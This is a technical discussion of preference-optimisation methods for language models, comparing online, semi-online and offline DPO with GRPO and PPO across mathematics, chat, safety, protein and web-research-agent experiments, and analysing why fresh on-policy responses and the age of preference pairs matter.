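### How different are online DPO and GRPO?

In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO also refreshed the reference model whenever they refreshed the generator, whereas offline DPO and GRPO kept it fixed. With s = 1, the reference model therefore matches the policy before each update. Both log-ratios are then zero, so every pair has a weight of β/2, and the loss no longer holds the policy near its starting point.

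What remains is very similar to GRPO. Suppose the policy writes N solutions to a problem, and a share c of them is correct. This version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a correct solution has an advantage of 1 − c and an incorrect one −c. Let ḡ₊ and ḡ₋ be the average gradients of the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions. Ignoring GRPO's small KL penalty, the average updates are

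$$\text{GRPO: } N\,c(1-c)\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-), \qquad \text{online DPO: } \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

For any one problem, the two updates point in the same direction. The only difference is that GRPO gives more weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. Both skip problems where every solution is correct or every solution is wrong. It is therefore not surprising that they produced similar scores.

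The chat runs are a better test of the DPO loss because every method kept its reference model fixed. Online DPO still did far better than offline DPO in these runs.

In mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed sometimes caused online DPO's responses to collapse to a very short length, and accuracy fell too. Early in training, the model's short solutions were more often correct than its long ones, so the preference pairs also trained it to be brief.

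Fresh responses seemed to prevent likelihood displacement. The team tried adding an SFT term on the preferred responses, one of the usual remedies, and it made no difference. They attribute this to the preferred responses not losing much probability anyway.

### Why does the age of a pair matter?

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested five explanations for the advantage of online training. They trained both the online and offline policies with IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared-error loss. An 11-billion-parameter model, whose preferences were treated as the "true" ones, labelled the training pairs and later judged the results. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the online policy, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then labelled the policy's fresh responses,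 so the online policy had no extra information about the true preferences.

The team compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model on four tasks: Reddit summaries, Chatbot Arena and two sets of Anthropic dialogues. Online training generally did better than offline training at a given divergence, and its best result was higher on every task. The team tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

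One possible explanation is that an online run covers a greater variety of responses than a fixed dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on the result. Without the shuffling, the new policy would have repeated the online run exactly, because the starting weights, loss and pairs were the same. The policy trained on the shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result.

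The order of the pairs therefore matters. A pair from late in an online run compares two responses that the starting model would hardly ever write, so training on it early does little to improve what the model writes at that point. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, which fits the success of semi-online DPO.

Offline training barely improved on the SFT model when both responses in every pair came from the final online policy, which suggests that the original dataset's problem wasn't simply poor responses. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better. A developer who has to use a fixed dataset should therefore generate at least part of it with the SFT model, even if a stronger model is available.

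The offline policies ranked responses better than the online policies did, but wrote worse ones. They ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the online policies did no better than chance. Online policies never train on those pairs, so their training does little to teach them the order. The implicit reward's accuracy on fixed pairs, which Lin and colleagues measured, is therefore a weak guide to the quality of a policy's responses.

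Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. The team also replaced IPO with SFT on the better of two responses, which raises the probability of that response without directly lowering the probability of the other. With this loss, online training still did better than training on the original dataset on most tasks, but the shuffled pairs worked about as well as fresh ones. Stale pairs seem to do more harm when the loss also lowers the probability of rejected responses, as IPO and DPO do.

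These experiments used older T5 models and didn't include PPO. They also used the 11-billion-parameter judge in place of human preferences, which are probably harder to learn.

### When do fresh responses help?

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue that the benefit depends on how far the best responses are from what the reference model usually writes. They tested this with artificial rewards based on length. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the best ones were rare under the reference model. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the reference model already produced often.

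When shorter was better, PPO improved faster if it used fresher responses. Freshness helped more when the preference data also differed from what the reference model wrote. It made almost no difference when the average length was best.

The paper also studies the "negative gradient", the part of an update that lowers the probability of a bad response. DPO and PPO both have it, while SFT on preferred responses doesn't. Offline DPO beat SFT when the best responses were rare and did about as well as SFT when the best responses were common.

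A simplified policy with a separate score for each possible response shows why the negative gradient and fresh sampling work well together. A step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected response raises the score of every other response in proportion to its current probability:

$$\Delta z_j \propto \pi(y_j\mid x) \qquad \text{for every } y_j \ne y_l$$

Here z_j is the score of response y_j, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Most of the benefit goes to the response the policy already writes most often, which is useful if that response is good. If it's bad, online training will soon sample it, reject it and lower its probability, but a fixed dataset may never contain it.

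On-policy DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO in the two tasks where short responses were rare. Tajwar and colleagues don't claim that it will always beat PPO, and the reward for brevity in these tasks is far simpler than a human preference. They also tested freshness on ordinary instructions, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Training on fresher responses again worked better, but these tests used other reinforcement learning methods in place of PPO.

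A similar pattern appears outside language. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) trained a protein structure model with DPO and scored it by TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, with a maximum of 1. On one protein, online DPO averaged 0.708 with a budget of 1,000 evaluations, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. With 100 evaluations, the two methods scored almost the same. Online training may need many evaluations before it outperforms offline training.

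### Where fresh responses weren't enough

Xu and colleagues used iterative DPO on SafeRLHF, starting from a model that had further SFT on safe responses. In each round, the model generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. The latest policy then became both the generator and the reference model for the next round.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harm score (lower is better) | Safe responses |
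|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |

Iterative DPO caught up with PPO on safety in two rounds, but it never became as helpful. It ended 7.4 points behind on helpfulness compared with the PPO run that had the same further SFT. The same happened with the original Llama 7B, where iterative DPO produced only safe responses but scored −2.79 on helpfulness, against 0.66 for PPO.

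The later rounds are hard to explain. After round 2, nearly all the policy's responses were safe, so most new pairs must have compared two safe responses. In SafeRLHF, the preferred response in such a pair should be the more helpful one. Yet helpfulness rose by only 0.3 over the last two rounds, while the harm score kept improving. The reward model may have continued to favour caution, but PPO became much more helpful with a reward learned from the same dataset, which counts against this explanation.

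Four rounds may have been too few for DPO to catch up. If PPO used a prompt from each of the dataset's 30,000 entries, it would have refreshed its responses about 290 times over five epochs with batches of 512.

Iterative DPO had closed most of the gap in reward on HH-RLHF, and the remaining difference was too small to detect in 100 comparisons. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 36, iterative DPO's better in 28, and the two equal in 36. People preferred PPO by 38 to 33.

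Iterative DPO also failed to improve on SFT at competitive programming, and Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test code. Shi and colleagues showed that, in theory, online DPO can also fall short of RLHF when the policy can't represent the ideal solution.

### Fixed pairs for research agents

Generating fresh responses is especially expensive for agents that search the web, because a single response may involve a dozen searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that fifty GRPO updates cost about 350 dollars in search fees and took about a day, at 20 to 30 minutes per update.

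They trained their own 8-billion-parameter agent offline instead. After SFT on 33,000 examples of successful research, the model made several attempts at each new task. Another language model scored the attempts, and the team paired the best two with the worst two, which gave about 21,000 pairs. All the attempts came from the SFT model, so the pairs were on-policy when DPO began. The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size whose training included online reinforcement learning.

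| Benchmark | OffSeeker after SFT | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, and each agent won on three benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a strong research agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning. But most of OffSeeker's ability came from SFT, and DPO added only 2.2 points on average. The two agents also trained on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what online training would have done for OffSeeker.

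Other results in the same paper suggest that reinforcement learning could have added more. WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, gained an average of 10.4 points from reinforcement learning on four of these benchmarks, while DPO added about 2.7 to OffSeeker on the same four. Reinforcement learning did much less for DeepDive-9B, which lost 0.6 points on one benchmark and gained 0.7 and 3.0 on two others.

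Pairs from other models can also help, as CodeDPO's did for programming. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback responses from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, DPO clearly beat using the preferred responses for SFT. DPO even raised the probability of the preferred responses, perhaps because the two responses in each pair differed so much in quality.

### Is the loss or the data to blame?

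In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, switching DPO from offline to online training raised its AlpacaEval score by 29.9 points and its Arena-Hard score by 12.2. Switching from online DPO to GRPO then lowered the AlpacaEval score by 7.9 points and raised the Arena-Hard score by 3.9. By this rough comparison, moving to fresh responses changed the scores about three to four times as much as changing the method did. Online training also beat offline training in Swamy and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries, which used the DPO loss for both.

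But the loss affects how much harm stale data can do. When Tang and colleagues trained on shuffled pairs, IPO fell well short of online training, while SFT on the better response did not. So the gap comes partly from combining old pairs with a loss that pushes rejected responses down. Plain SFT isn't a good solution, though, because it lacks that push, which helped DPO reach rare responses in Tajwar and colleagues' tests.

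Keeping the data fixed and changing the loss would separate their effects more cleanly. *Humanline* (2025) describes how to do this with GRPO by treating each pair in an existing preference dataset as a group of two. With rewards of 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one, GRPO's normalisation gives advantages of 1 and −1. The update then raises one response and lowers the other, much as DPO does, apart from GRPO's clipping and its separate KL penalty. Offline GRPO should therefore share many of DPO's problems with stale pairs.

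The strongest evidence against DPO's loss itself comes from SafeRLHF and competitive programming, where iterative DPO trained on the model's own responses and still did worse than PPO. On both tasks, DPO refreshed its responses far less often than PPO did, and many of the programming pairs still included a solution from the dataset. Running DPO on those tasks with a refresh every ten updates would show whether the loss caused the gap.
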